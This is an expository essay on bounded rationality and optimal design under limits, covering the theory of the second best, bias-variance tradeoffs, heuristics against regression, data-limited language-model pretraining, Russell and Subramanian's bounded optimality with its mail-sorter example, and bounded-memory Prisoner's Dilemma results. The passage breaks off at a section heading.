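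If every policy is available, at least one of the best never randomises. Singh and colleagues show that this need not hold among memoryless policies, and that the loss from not randomising can be arbitrarily large, because R can be any size. The policy that tosses a coin can also do arbitrarily worse than an agent that sees the state. Its regret is zero against the other memoryless policies and R per step against the policy that alternates actions.

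In another example, the agent's choice of action matters after only one of three observations. Making one action more likely after that observation raises the value of the second observation and lowers the value of the third. No memoryless policy is therefore best from every starting point, so one has to weight the starting points to define "the best memoryless policy".

A small class can still be hard to search. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method always finds it quickly in large problems. The same paper notes that memoryless policies often perform fairly well. The main alternative is to let the agent estimate its hidden state from memory. *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, by Williams and Singh, describes such methods as notorious for the amount of computation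 they need.

### The second best

Economists know a general version of this result as the theory of the second best. If an optimum requires several conditions to hold together and one of them cannot hold, satisfying the others may be a mistake. The theory is named after an article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, recounts how the economist Harry Johnson encouraged the article's publication in 1956. The idea is older, and *Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, traces it to Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson.

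A polluting monopoly is a standard case. Suppose each unit of a good costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to a river, and the Qth unit is worth 10 − Q to its buyer. The net benefit to everyone is then 4Q − Q²/2, which is highest at Q = 4.

| | Output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, pollution untaxed | 4 | 8 |
| Competition, pollution untaxed | 8 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution taxed at 4 | 2 | 6 |
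| Competition, pollution taxed at 4 | 4 | 8 |

The ideal market has competition and a pollution tax equal to the damage. A government that can introduce only one of them does better to introduce neither, because the monopolist's restriction of output happens to offset the pollution exactly. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* makes the general point that removing one of several violations may not help and that adding another may. It also criticizes the theory's use in policy analysis as filling imaginary boxes. This criticism has some merit, since the theory alone does not identify which departures from the ideal are improvements. Finding them takes a calculation like the one above, with numbers that a real government may not have.

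A perfect policy in the two-state environment matches each action to the state and never randomizes. A memoryless agent cannot match its actions to the state, and if it also never randomizes, it gets −R per step, the lowest possible average reward. The beginner in the chess example likewise did worse by copying the grandmaster's sacrifice than by playing a move no grandmaster would choose.

So the best limited policy need not resemble the best unlimited one, at least if resemblance means taking similar actions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a quantity that would ideally be 6 but has to stay below 6, where the best achievable value may be 2 rather than something close to 6. He adds that the best achievable option may still be the closest to the ideal if we describe options by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better. That seems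 right, but it doesn't help a designer much. Measured by reward, the fair coin is closer to perfect play than the other memoryless policies, but a designer has to know the rewards already to see this. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theory of second best beyond economic institutions to the choice of abstract moral and political principles.

### Approximation and estimation error

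So far the restrictions on the class have only done harm. With limited data, they can also help. Let f̂ be the rule that an algorithm learns from its data, f_F the best rule in its class, and f⋆ the best of all rules. The total shortfall is then the sum of two parts:

L(f̂) − L(f⋆) = [L(f_F) − L(f⋆)] + [L(f̂) − L(f_F)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is the error caused by leaving f⋆ out of the class. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample may not be enough to identify the best member of the class. If a program stops before it has found the best fit to its data, the second bracket also includes optimisation error. A larger class usually has less approximation error and more estimation error.

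Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 1, and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 9. One learner ignores the data and always guesses 0. Its class contains only that guess, so it has no estimation error, and its squared error is always 1. Another learner can guess any number and uses the sample mean. It has no approximation error, but its expected squared error is 9/n after n measurements.

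| Measurements | Always guess 0 | Sample mean | Sample mean × n/(n + 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With fewer than nine measurements, always guessing 0 is better than using the sample mean, even though 0 is certainly wrong and the sample mean is right on average. The two tie at nine measurements, and the sample mean is better with more. Neither learner is short of memory or time, and the ranking depends only on the amount of data.

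The last column shows the results for a third learner, which pulls the sample mean towards 0, less strongly as data accumulate. It beats both others at every sample size. If the noise is normal, it is also Bayes-optimal under a normal prior for the mean, centred on 0 with a variance of 1. Its advantage depends on that prior being reasonable. If the true mean were 3, the third learner's expected error after nine measurements would be 2.5, against 1 for the sample mean and 9 for the guess of 0.

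Guessing 0 beats the sample mean when n is less than 9 divided by the square of the true mean. If the true mean is 0.1, guessing 0 is better until n reaches 900, but if it is 3, the two methods already tie at n = 1. The learner does not know the true mean, so it does not know when to switch.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the sample better, but polynomials of degree 4 best predicted the temperature on other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3 and added noise. With 30 observations, polynomials of degree 2 predicted better than those of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 class contains the true curve.

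They describe this in terms of bias and variance:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and what an algorithm learns on average over many samples, and variance measures how much the result changes from one sample to the next. For the guess of 0 and the sample mean, squared bias equals the approximation error and variance equals the estimation error. These two ways of dividing the error do not always match, since the third learner is biased even though its class contains the true mean.

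### Simple heuristics against regression

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people rely on simple rules partly because such rules predict well from small samples. The best-known evidence is a 1999 comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, which Gigerenzer and Brighton review. It used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a regression textbook. Each task was to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, for example which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, given cues such as their writing scores.

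Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues. The comparison set it against two heuristics, tallying and take-the-best. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them. Take-the-best ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue is correct when it distinguishes between two options. It then decides by the first cue in the ranking that distinguishes between the two options at hand and ignores the rest. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while tallying and regression used 7.7.

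The researchers fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Regression fitted the known cases best, but both heuristics predicted the new cases more accurately on average over the 20 data sets, and take-the-best was the most accurate. The 95% confidence interval for each method on each data set was at most 0.4 percentage points. In talks at the time, Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

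Ordinary regression is a fairly weak benchmark when data are scarce, because it has no safeguard against overfitting. Chater and colleagues (2003) therefore tested take-the-best on city populations against a neural network, a decision-tree program and methods that compare each new case with stored examples. Take-the-best did at least as well as the other methods when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and worse with larger samples. Brighton later found that their test cases had included the training cases, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested only on new cases, take-the-best was more accurate than all the other methods at every sample size.

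Even so, Gigerenzer and Brighton do not claim that heuristics always predict best. Early studies found that tallying succeeds when the cues predict the outcome only moderately well, when the cues are correlated, and when there are at most about ten cases per cue. To learn when take-the-best succeeds, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that re-ranks the remaining cues to account for those already used. The more elaborate version predicted better in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, although take-the-best had no bias there. Take-the-best predicted better in another artificial environment, where the cues overlapped heavily. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both cases.

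They conclude that where less information gives more accuracy, a mind would gain nothing from a complex strategy even if thinking were free. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), dispute this. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second is a penalty on large weights. If θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ pulls the weights towards zero, much as the third learner pulled the sample mean, and has the same effect as a stronger prior centred on zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but become equal relative to one another. The model's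 choice then depends only on how many cues favour each option, which is tallying. A related construction gives take-the-best.

Tallying and regression are therefore two ends of a range, and Parpart and colleagues tested models between them on the same 20 data sets. The intermediate models predicted best in all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. Ordinary regression even beat tallying in these tests, because the methods were given the direction of each cue, so regression could not get it wrong. When the methods had to learn the directions from the data, the heuristics' advantage on small samples returned. In a data set on house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

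Their result is good evidence that heuristics succeed because of the strong prior they imply, and that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. It does not settle how strong a prior a learner with 20 cases should use, because the graphs show which strength predicted best on the test cases, and the learner has to choose before it sees them. The learner could use cross-validation, for which Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee. In a simple version, it trains m candidate methods on half of its n examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Its expected error rate then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n). With 20 candidate strengths, this bound is less than 2 percentage points for 10,000 examples but 39 points for 20 examples, so the guarantee is nearly useless for the small samples on which the heuristics do best. The actual loss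 may well be much smaller than the bound.

For a small sample, a heuristic is often the best choice if the only options are tallying, take-the-best and ordinary regression, but usually not if the learner has some way to choose from the whole range of priors.

### Language models with fixed data and ample computation

Developers of large language models may soon be short of data but not of computation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year. They asked how good a model could be if it were trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That is very little text by commercial standards, but it let them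 use far more computation per token than developers normally do. They measured the models' loss on text they had not seen, where a lower loss is better.

The usual response to a shortage of text is to train on it repeatedly and make the model larger. Both helped up to a point and then made the predictions worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, did worse than one with 600 million. A larger network can represent roughly everything a smaller one can, so its approximation error should be no greater. The extra loss must come from what the training procedure did with the data. The lowest loss with this approach was 3.75.

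The remedy resembles ridge regression. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength. Once they had tuned this and other settings for each size, larger models were always better. The loss for a model with N billion parameters closely followed the curve

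0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43.

The curve implies that no model trained in this way, however large, would get below 3.43 on the same text.

Averaging the outputs of several models did better. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a 300-million-parameter model on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of the data. Three copies together already had a lower loss than 3.43, and the trend levelled off at 3.34 as the number of copies grew. Large groups did better when each member was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than was best for a single model, so that each member overfitted more. These settings lowered the limit to 3.27. This is roughly what one would expect from the theory of the second best, since averaging removes much of the harm that overfitting does to a single model.

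Making both the models and the groups larger gave an estimated limit of 3.17, and the standard recipe would need about 5.17 times as much text to match it. These limits are extrapolated from a few model sizes, and the last one is extrapolated from other estimated limits. The best group that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens. In a separate test, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

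Another of their experiments helps distinguish a limit of the class from a limit of the learning algorithm. A group of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32. Kim and colleagues used this group to generate new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new model of the same size on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size they had trained directly. All the information came from the same 200 million tokens, so the class of 300-million-parameter models contained a much better model than direct training had found, and the data were sufficient to find it. For the same reason, 3.17 is only the estimated limit of the best recipe they tried, and another recipe might achieve a lower loss from the same text.

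## The best program for a given machine

A chess player can see the whole position and still run out of time to work out what follows from it, so more data would not help. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon suggested that people in such situations set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. He later called this satisficing. For two middle-game chess positions, he estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go about 10²⁴ ways, but that a player looking only for a clearly won position would need to examine fewer than 100 of them.

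How well satisficing works depends on the aspiration level. In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The best plan is to accept only offers above $16,250 on the first day and above $15,000 on the second, which brings in $16,953 on average. A seller who holds out for $15,000 on both days averages $16,875, only $78 less, but one who holds out for $19,000 averages $15,855. Simon showed that, under the best plan, each day's acceptance price equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day. Calculating these prices requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers to come. Simon thought that a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price and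 adjust it as offers came in, without calculating any probabilities.

In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz objected that satisficing can give up a lot when the stakes are high. He was working on systems to advise doctors, where a better diagnosis may come too late to be useful, so he weighed the value of an answer against the harm of delay. He used the term bounded optimality for making the best use of computation, given assumptions about the problems to come and the resources for reasoning about them. He warned that this might not always be well defined, and that confirming a system was using its time optimally could take much of that time. As a more practical goal, he proposed comparing agents that all choose from the same fixed set of reasoning strategies, and called this relative bounded optimality. In a later summary, *Bounded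 optimality*, he added that different constraints on a system define different classes of bounded optimality.

Horvitz left open which set of designs to optimize over. Russell and Subramanian settled this in 1995 by choosing the set of all programs that a particular machine can run.

### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish bounded optimality from three other ideas of what makes an agent rational. Chess under a clock separates all four.

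| Notion | What the agent has to do | What this means in timed chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the action with the highest expected value at every moment, given its information | It plays the best move without spending any time on finding it |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when it started to deliberate | It finds the right move long after it has lost on time |
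| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carry out whichever computation leads to the best result, allowing for the time it takes | It examines exactly the lines that lead to the best move it could have reached in time |
| Bounded optimality | Run a program that does at least as well as any other program for the same machine | It scores as many points on average as the machine allows |

Perfect rationality requires an agent to work out the implications of its information instantly, so no real agent is perfectly rational except in trivial environments. The agent doesn't need to know everything, because the expected values depend on its own information.

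Most early AI research aimed at calculative rationality, which means designing programs that would eventually give the right answer. Researchers then looked for shortcuts and approximations to speed these programs up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are often poor starting points, though they say they have not proved this. Their suspicion is consistent with the theory of the second best.

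Metalevel rationality, which they take to be roughly what the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, counts the time spent analysing moves but not the time spent choosing what to analyse. If the best move is a knight sacrifice, a metalevel-rational program looks at the sacrifice early and examines just enough variations to choose it. But a program that doesn't yet know the best move has no obvious way of knowing which variations to examine, and working this out may take longer than solving the original problem.

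Bounded optimality avoids this problem because the designer compares whole programs. Suppose a program always examines captures before other moves, which wastes half its time in some positions. It can still be bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run does better on average over all the games it may play. Choosing what to compute also uses time on the clock, so its effect is already included in the program's score.

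### Feasible policies

To make this exact, Russell and Subramanian separate an agent's behaviour from the program and machine that produce it. An agent function f is a policy that never randomises. Time passes in steps, and the action at any step can be to do nothing, as when the agent is still computing.

The architecture M is the machine, and L_M is the set of all programs that it can run. A program ℓ has an internal state i, which is its working memory. At each step, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest observation o, carries out a limited number of instructions, and produces a new internal state i′ and an action a:

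M(ℓ, i, o) = (i′, a).

Repeating this step by step for every possible sequence of observations gives an agent function, written Agent(ℓ, M). The feasible agent functions are those that some program produces on this machine:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(ℓ, M) for some ℓ in L_M }.

A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, but feasible only if a program on machine M returns the output at the right step. The function that gives the best chess move in every position is computable, because a search to the end of the game would find the move. As far as anyone knows, it is not feasible on any existing computer. A program that runs this search has a different agent function, because it loses on time before it finds the move.

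Memory also limits which agent functions are feasible. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits. It has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, but there are far more agent functions than programs. If the agent makes one of two observations at each step and has two actions to choose from, there are 2²⁷ possible sequences of 27 observations, so there are 2^(2²⁷) ways of responding at step 27 alone. This is the square of the number of programs. Even with an infinitely fast processor, the machine could implement almost none of the possible agent functions.

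In these terms, Definition 5 in their paper describes a perfectly rational agent:

f_opt ∈ argmax { V(f, E) : f is any agent function }.

Definition 6 describes a bounded-optimal one:

ℓ_opt ∈ argmax { V(Agent(ℓ, M), E) : ℓ ∈ L_M }.

E is again the weighted set of environments. Definition 5 does not mention a machine, so f_opt is the same for a pocket calculator and a supercomputer, and often neither can produce it. Definition 6 applies the general formula for relative optimality with Feasible(M) as the permitted set. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be unbeaten by the others, so a bounded-optimal program always exists on such a machine.

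Knowing that the program exists is not much help in finding it. Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and turn to a much simpler kind of machine.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

The simpler machine runs decision rules, each of which takes a fixed time and then recommends an action. A rule's quality is the expected reward from taking that action. A program is a sequence of rules that the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

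Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules. Rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The machine gets no advance notice of the deadline but receives a signal when it arrives.

A rule on its own is worth its quality multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time. Rule 2 has quality 0.5 and finishes in half of all cases, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 has quality 0.7 but finishes in only 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

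In a sequence, each rule after the first adds its improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not passed when that rule finishes. Rule 1 followed by rule 2 is worth 0.2 × 0.8, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the improvement from 0.2 to 0.5 at the seventh second, which again comes to 0.25. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of the full sequence, which is also 0.25. The other values in the table are arithmetic on their example, with every run time halved in the last column.

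| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rule 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Rule 1, then 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 1, then 3 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Rule 2, then 3 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Rule 1, then 2, then 3 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The best single rule depends on the hardware. Rule 2 is better than rule 3 on the original machine but worse on the fast one, although the rules, rewards and deadlines are the same. Moving rule 2 to the fast machine would raise its value from 0.25 to 0.375, still 0.08 below the best value achievable on that machine.

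Definition 5 leaves all of this out. The set of all agent functions includes one that gives rule 3's answer as soon as the problem appears, which is worth 0.7 on any machine. A designer who aimed at calculative rationality would probably run rule 3 by itself, since it eventually gives the best answer. Rule 3 alone earns 0.21 on the original machine, less than rule 2.

One sequence, rule 2 followed by rule 3, ties for best on both machines. The many ties in the table come from the choice of numbers, because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its run time. For example, putting rule 1 before rule 3 on the original machine adds 0.14, because the machine has an answer worth 0.2 if the deadline falls during the seven seconds when rule 3 is running. But rule 3 finishes two seconds later, which subtracts 0.7 × 0.2, also 0.14.

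With a small change in the numbers, no program is best on both machines. If rule 1 has a quality of 0.3, the best value on the original machine is 0.30, from rule 1 followed by rule 2. (Adding rule 3 at the end makes no difference, because it never finishes.) On the fast machine, the best program is rule 1 followed by rule 3, which is worth 0.49.

The best program also depends on the kind of deadline. If the deadline is always exactly 5 seconds, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the single best rule that finishes by then. With the original qualities, this is rule 2 on the slow machine and rule 3 on the fast one, and running anything first would only waste time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the result, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its run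 time. If that loss is 0.15 per second, every rule on the slow machine has a negative net value, but rule 3 on the fast machine has a net value of 0.175.

A designer can compare every program by hand when there are three rules, but 40 rules allow more than a trillion programs, even after leaving out sequences that put a better rule before a worse one. Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming to avoid checking them one by one, building the best long sequences out of the best short ones. For each rule and each finishing time, the method records the highest value of any sequence that ends with that rule at that time. To extend a sequence, it adds the improvement from the new rule in the cases where the deadline comes after that rule finishes. For 40 rules that take from 1 to 40 seconds, this needs roughly 1.3 million comparisons. The designer makes them once, before the machine starts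 work, so they use none of the machine's time.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation of an automatic mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin, scoring 1 if the bin is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It can also put a letter in a reject bin, which takes no time and is worth at least as much as a mistake. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the last one, the machine jams. The simulated machine avoids jams because it receives a signal when a letter arrives and immediately acts on the best answer it has.

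An existing sorter used a single neural network to read the postcodes. The simulation had 40 networks to choose from, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that a network taking t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). By this formula, a one-second network is right 59% of the time, a two-second network 83% and a five-second network 99%, so run times beyond five seconds add very little accuracy.

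The simulation compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule was to use the network whose run time equalled the average gap between letters, and the other was to use a network with a 90% chance of finishing before the next letter. All four programs could reject a letter if no network had finished.

The best sequence and the best single network both achieved the most per second at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better with the same hardware and networks. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them. A short network at the start gives a usable answer if the next letter comes early, while a single long network gives none until it finishes.

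The rules of thumb worked only at some speeds. Choosing a network with a 90% chance of finishing did badly when the average gap was 3 seconds or less, but about as well as the best single network when the gap was more than 4 seconds. Matching the run time to the average gap did as well as the best single network when the gap was 2 seconds or less, but far worse when it was more than 5. A designer who tested either rule at only one speed could easily have thought it was close to optimal.

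In another test, the gaps between letters always averaged 20 seconds but varied by different amounts. The sequence did about equally well however much the gaps varied, and its advantage over the best single network grew as they became less regular. The results on deadlines would lead one to expect this, since one well-chosen network is as good as any sequence when the gap is always the same, but irregular gaps make it valuable to have an answer ready early. Russell and Subramanian suggest more generally that a limited agent should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

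The 7% gain is specific to the accuracy formula they assumed, and they did not test real networks on real letters. Their proof that the sequence is optimal covers only programs that run these networks in a fixed order. A more flexible program, such as one that stops as soon as one network is confident or passes one network's partial results to the next, could well do better, but the machine they define cannot run it.

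A metalevel-rational sorter would do better than any of these programs, since for each letter it would run the fastest network that reads it correctly. For some letters that would be the one-second network. But nobody can build such a sorter without a way to tell, before reading a letter, which networks will read it correctly.

### What the designer has to know

These results assume that the designer knows the quality and run time of every rule and the probability of each deadline. A mistake about any of these can lead the designer to choose the wrong program. Suppose the designer of the three-rule machine thinks deadlines fall between 0 and 10 seconds, but they fall between 0 and 20. The designer installs rule 2, which earns 0.375, although rule 3 would earn 0.455. These values are the same as on the machine that is twice as fast, because doubling the available time has the same effect as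 halving every run time. The best program depends on how fast the machine is compared with its environment, so a designer who knows everything about the machine may still choose badly.

These values also depend on the signal at the deadline. Without it, nothing prompts the machine to act before its sequence ends, so with rule 1 followed by rule 2 it acts at the seventh second or not at all, and the program is worth only 0.15. Rule 2 alone is still worth 0.25. Russell and Subramanian mention deadlines without a signal but do not analyse them. Their example is a researcher who keeps improving a paper at the risk that someone else will publish first.

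They also assume that each problem is separate from the next. Sending a letter to the wrong bin doesn't change which letter comes next, and spending ten seconds on it doesn't reduce the time available for the others. In chess, each move changes the later positions, and time spent on it leaves less for the rest of the game. The method for finding the best sequence therefore doesn't apply to chess, although the definition of bounded optimality still does.

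Russell and Subramanian relax some of these assumptions. They put an upper bound on the loss when a learning algorithm has to estimate the rules and their qualities from examples, and they define a looser, asymptotic version of bounded optimality that depends less on the machine's exact speed.

### Limited memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists had already found a case where choosing among programs instead of actions changes the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

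If the players meet for exactly 100 rounds and know this, then in every equilibrium both defect in all 100 rounds and get 1 each time. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the 99th, and the same reasoning runs back to the first, so the threat of punishment cannot sustain cooperation in any round. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that real players in experiments do cooperate to some extent.

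The argument changes if each player has to use a small finite automaton, a very simple model of a computer with a fixed number of states. The automaton's current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action determine its next state. For example, a two-state automaton can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever.

Against this automaton, defecting before the last round gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every remaining round, so defecting is profitable only in the last round. But an automaton needs 100 states to cooperate 99 times and then defect, because it has to count the rounds. If neither player can use more than 99 states, a pair of the two-state automata is in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

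Neyman's theorem, published in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), goes much further. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each player's limit is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. The players may have to choose their automata at random. If a million rounds is enough for k = 3, the limits can be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states. Most limits in this range are large enough for an automaton to count to the last round. The limit stops mattering only when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman shows that the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as in the game without limits.

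Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. Each player still chooses the automaton that earns the most, given the other player's choice. For a single agent in a fixed set of environments, such as the mail sorter, removing policies can never raise the best value. Here the limits raise both players' payoffs from 1 per round to nearly 3, because each player is part of the other's environment and the limits apply to both.

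Limited memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, and each needs only one state. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows more generally that, with suitable memory limits, long two-player games have equilibria with nearly any combination of average payoffs the game can produce, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other can force on them.

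It also matters whether memory is limited or penalized. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered players who can use automata of any size but prefer the smaller of two that earn the same. He proved that cooperation then cannot be the outcome, even if the game goes on forever. Suppose each player has a two-state automaton that cooperates in one state and punishes the other player in the second. As long as both cooperate, neither uses its punishing state, so each player would rather have a one-state automaton that always cooperates. Once one player switches to it, the other does better to defect. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that the full range of equilibrium payoffs is possible again, even with a penalty for memory, if players can use mixed automata, which let them choose an automaton at random.

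## When finding the best program is itself costly

The designer of the mail sorter could find the best sequence of networks because the machine ran them in a fixed order and the designer already knew how good each one was. For a less restricted machine, there may be no method much quicker than trying every program, and even an 8-megabyte computer can run far too many programs for that. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar difficulty about single decisions. Expected utility theory requires a person who bets on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would "entail paradox".

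Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why a paradox seems likely. Economists often assume that a limited agent makes imperfect choices but picks the best procedure for making them. If it is too limited to choose its actions perfectly, it is odd to assume that it chooses its procedures perfectly. The objection has four steps:

1. A limited agent is optimal only if it uses the best decision procedure it can.
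2. Choosing that procedure is also a decision problem, and often a harder one, because the agent has to work out how well each procedure would do on the original problem.
3. An agent that cannot solve the original problem perfectly has no reason to expect that it can solve the harder one perfectly.
4. It therefore needs a further procedure for choosing its procedure, and the same argument applies to that one.

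Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that takes into account the computation needed to solve P. Solving F(P) also takes computation, so the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on forever. Das observes that researchers almost always stop at F(P) and assume this is good enough.

People do stop deliberating at some point, so *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, discusses the regress as part of a challenge to the common assumption that optimizing makes an agent rational.

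### Thinking longer or acting now

In 1971, I. J. Good defined type II rationality as maximizing expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". An agent can try to do this by metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations are worth doing before it acts. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for this around 1990. In their method, the value of a computation is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after it, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost of the computation. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is therefore never worth doing.

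Lipman gives the example of a person who can take either $100 or a payment of $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is written in front of them, so they have all the information they need, but they don't know what it implies. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the number is prime.

If they act now, they should take the second payment, which is worth 0.6 × $200 = $120. If they test the number first, they will take $100 when it is prime and $200 when it is not, for an average of $160. The test is therefore worth $40 minus its cost, so they should run it if it costs $10.

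The result depends on their initial belief. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of this length is prime, so for a number picked at random, the test would be worth about 9 cents before subtracting its cost. A 40% chance makes sense only if they suspect that whoever made the offer chose a prime on purpose.

Suppose they don't know whether their software can handle such a large number. The test costs $10 if it can and $90 if it can't, and both are equally likely. The average cost is $50, which is more than $40, so they should take the second payment without testing. But the software's manual states which cost applies. If they read it, they can run the test only when it costs $10 and otherwise take the second payment immediately, for an average of $135. Reading the manual is therefore worth up to $15. The manual may be long and confusing, so they may also want to think about whether to read it, which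 starts a regress.

Where they stop deliberating matters little in this case. Even a free and instant answer would be worth only $160 on average, so acting immediately costs them at most $40, however many levels of deliberation they could have added. This is a good reason to stop early when the stakes are small, but a weaker one when a mistake could be very expensive. The $40 figure also depends on the accuracy of the 40% estimate.

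According to Das, almost all the metareasoning algorithms that AI researchers have developed are myopic or have guarantees only in very particular cases. A myopic algorithm evaluates each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. Suppose the test has two stages that cost $5 each, and the first stage reveals nothing by itself. A myopic agent values the first stage at −$5 and never starts, although the two stages together would gain $30.

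Russell and Subramanian consider such methods useful but see no reason to think they are optimal. They think only the design of the whole program, which will face many decisions, can justify a less than ideal computation.

### A fixed point for the theorist

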